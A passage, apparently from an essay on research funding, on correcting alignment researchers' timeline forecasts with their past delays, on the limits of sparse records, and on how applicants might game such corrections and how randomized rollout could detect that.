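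With only four projects, the standard error of that average is about 0.4 doublings, so a reasonable range for the corrected estimate is roughly 11 to 19 years. The funder could narrow the range by shrinking the researcher's factor towards the average for similar researchers. The record should include unfinished projects, because otherwise the worst delays won't count until those projects end, if they ever do.

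The larger problem for an alignment agenda is that almost no earlier agendas have been finished. Researchers in the field have finished plenty of papers and software tools, but most of these took months rather than decades. Someone who takes twice as long as planned to write a paper won't necessarily take twice as long as planned to complete an agenda. All four projects in the example also succeeded eventually, so a funder can't use their delays to estimate the chance of complete failure.

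Corrections also become less reliable once people expect them. A standard discount gives every applicant a reason to exaggerate. A personal correction is harder to exploit, because a researcher who exaggerates now will face a larger correction next time. But a researcher can still build up a misleading record, for example by always promising papers in twelve months when they expect them to take six. Their projects then take half as long as forecast, so a funder who applies the same factor to their agenda will read "10 years" as five. Using only past forecasts of similar length would prevent this, but alignment researchers have few finished projects of that length.

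People may take several years to learn how to exploit a new rule. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss this risk for the ICML rankings in *Rejoinder*. Because the conference is annual, authors can experiment, copy one another and find out which rankings help them. Su and colleagues recommend starting with uses of the rankings that matter little to authors, and introducing them at random or in stages so that organizers can see how behaviour changes.

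A funder could do the same by telling a random half of applicants that it will use past forecasts to correct their estimates. If the applicants who were told say five years on average and the others say seven, a correction based on old proposals is too small by a factor of 1.4.
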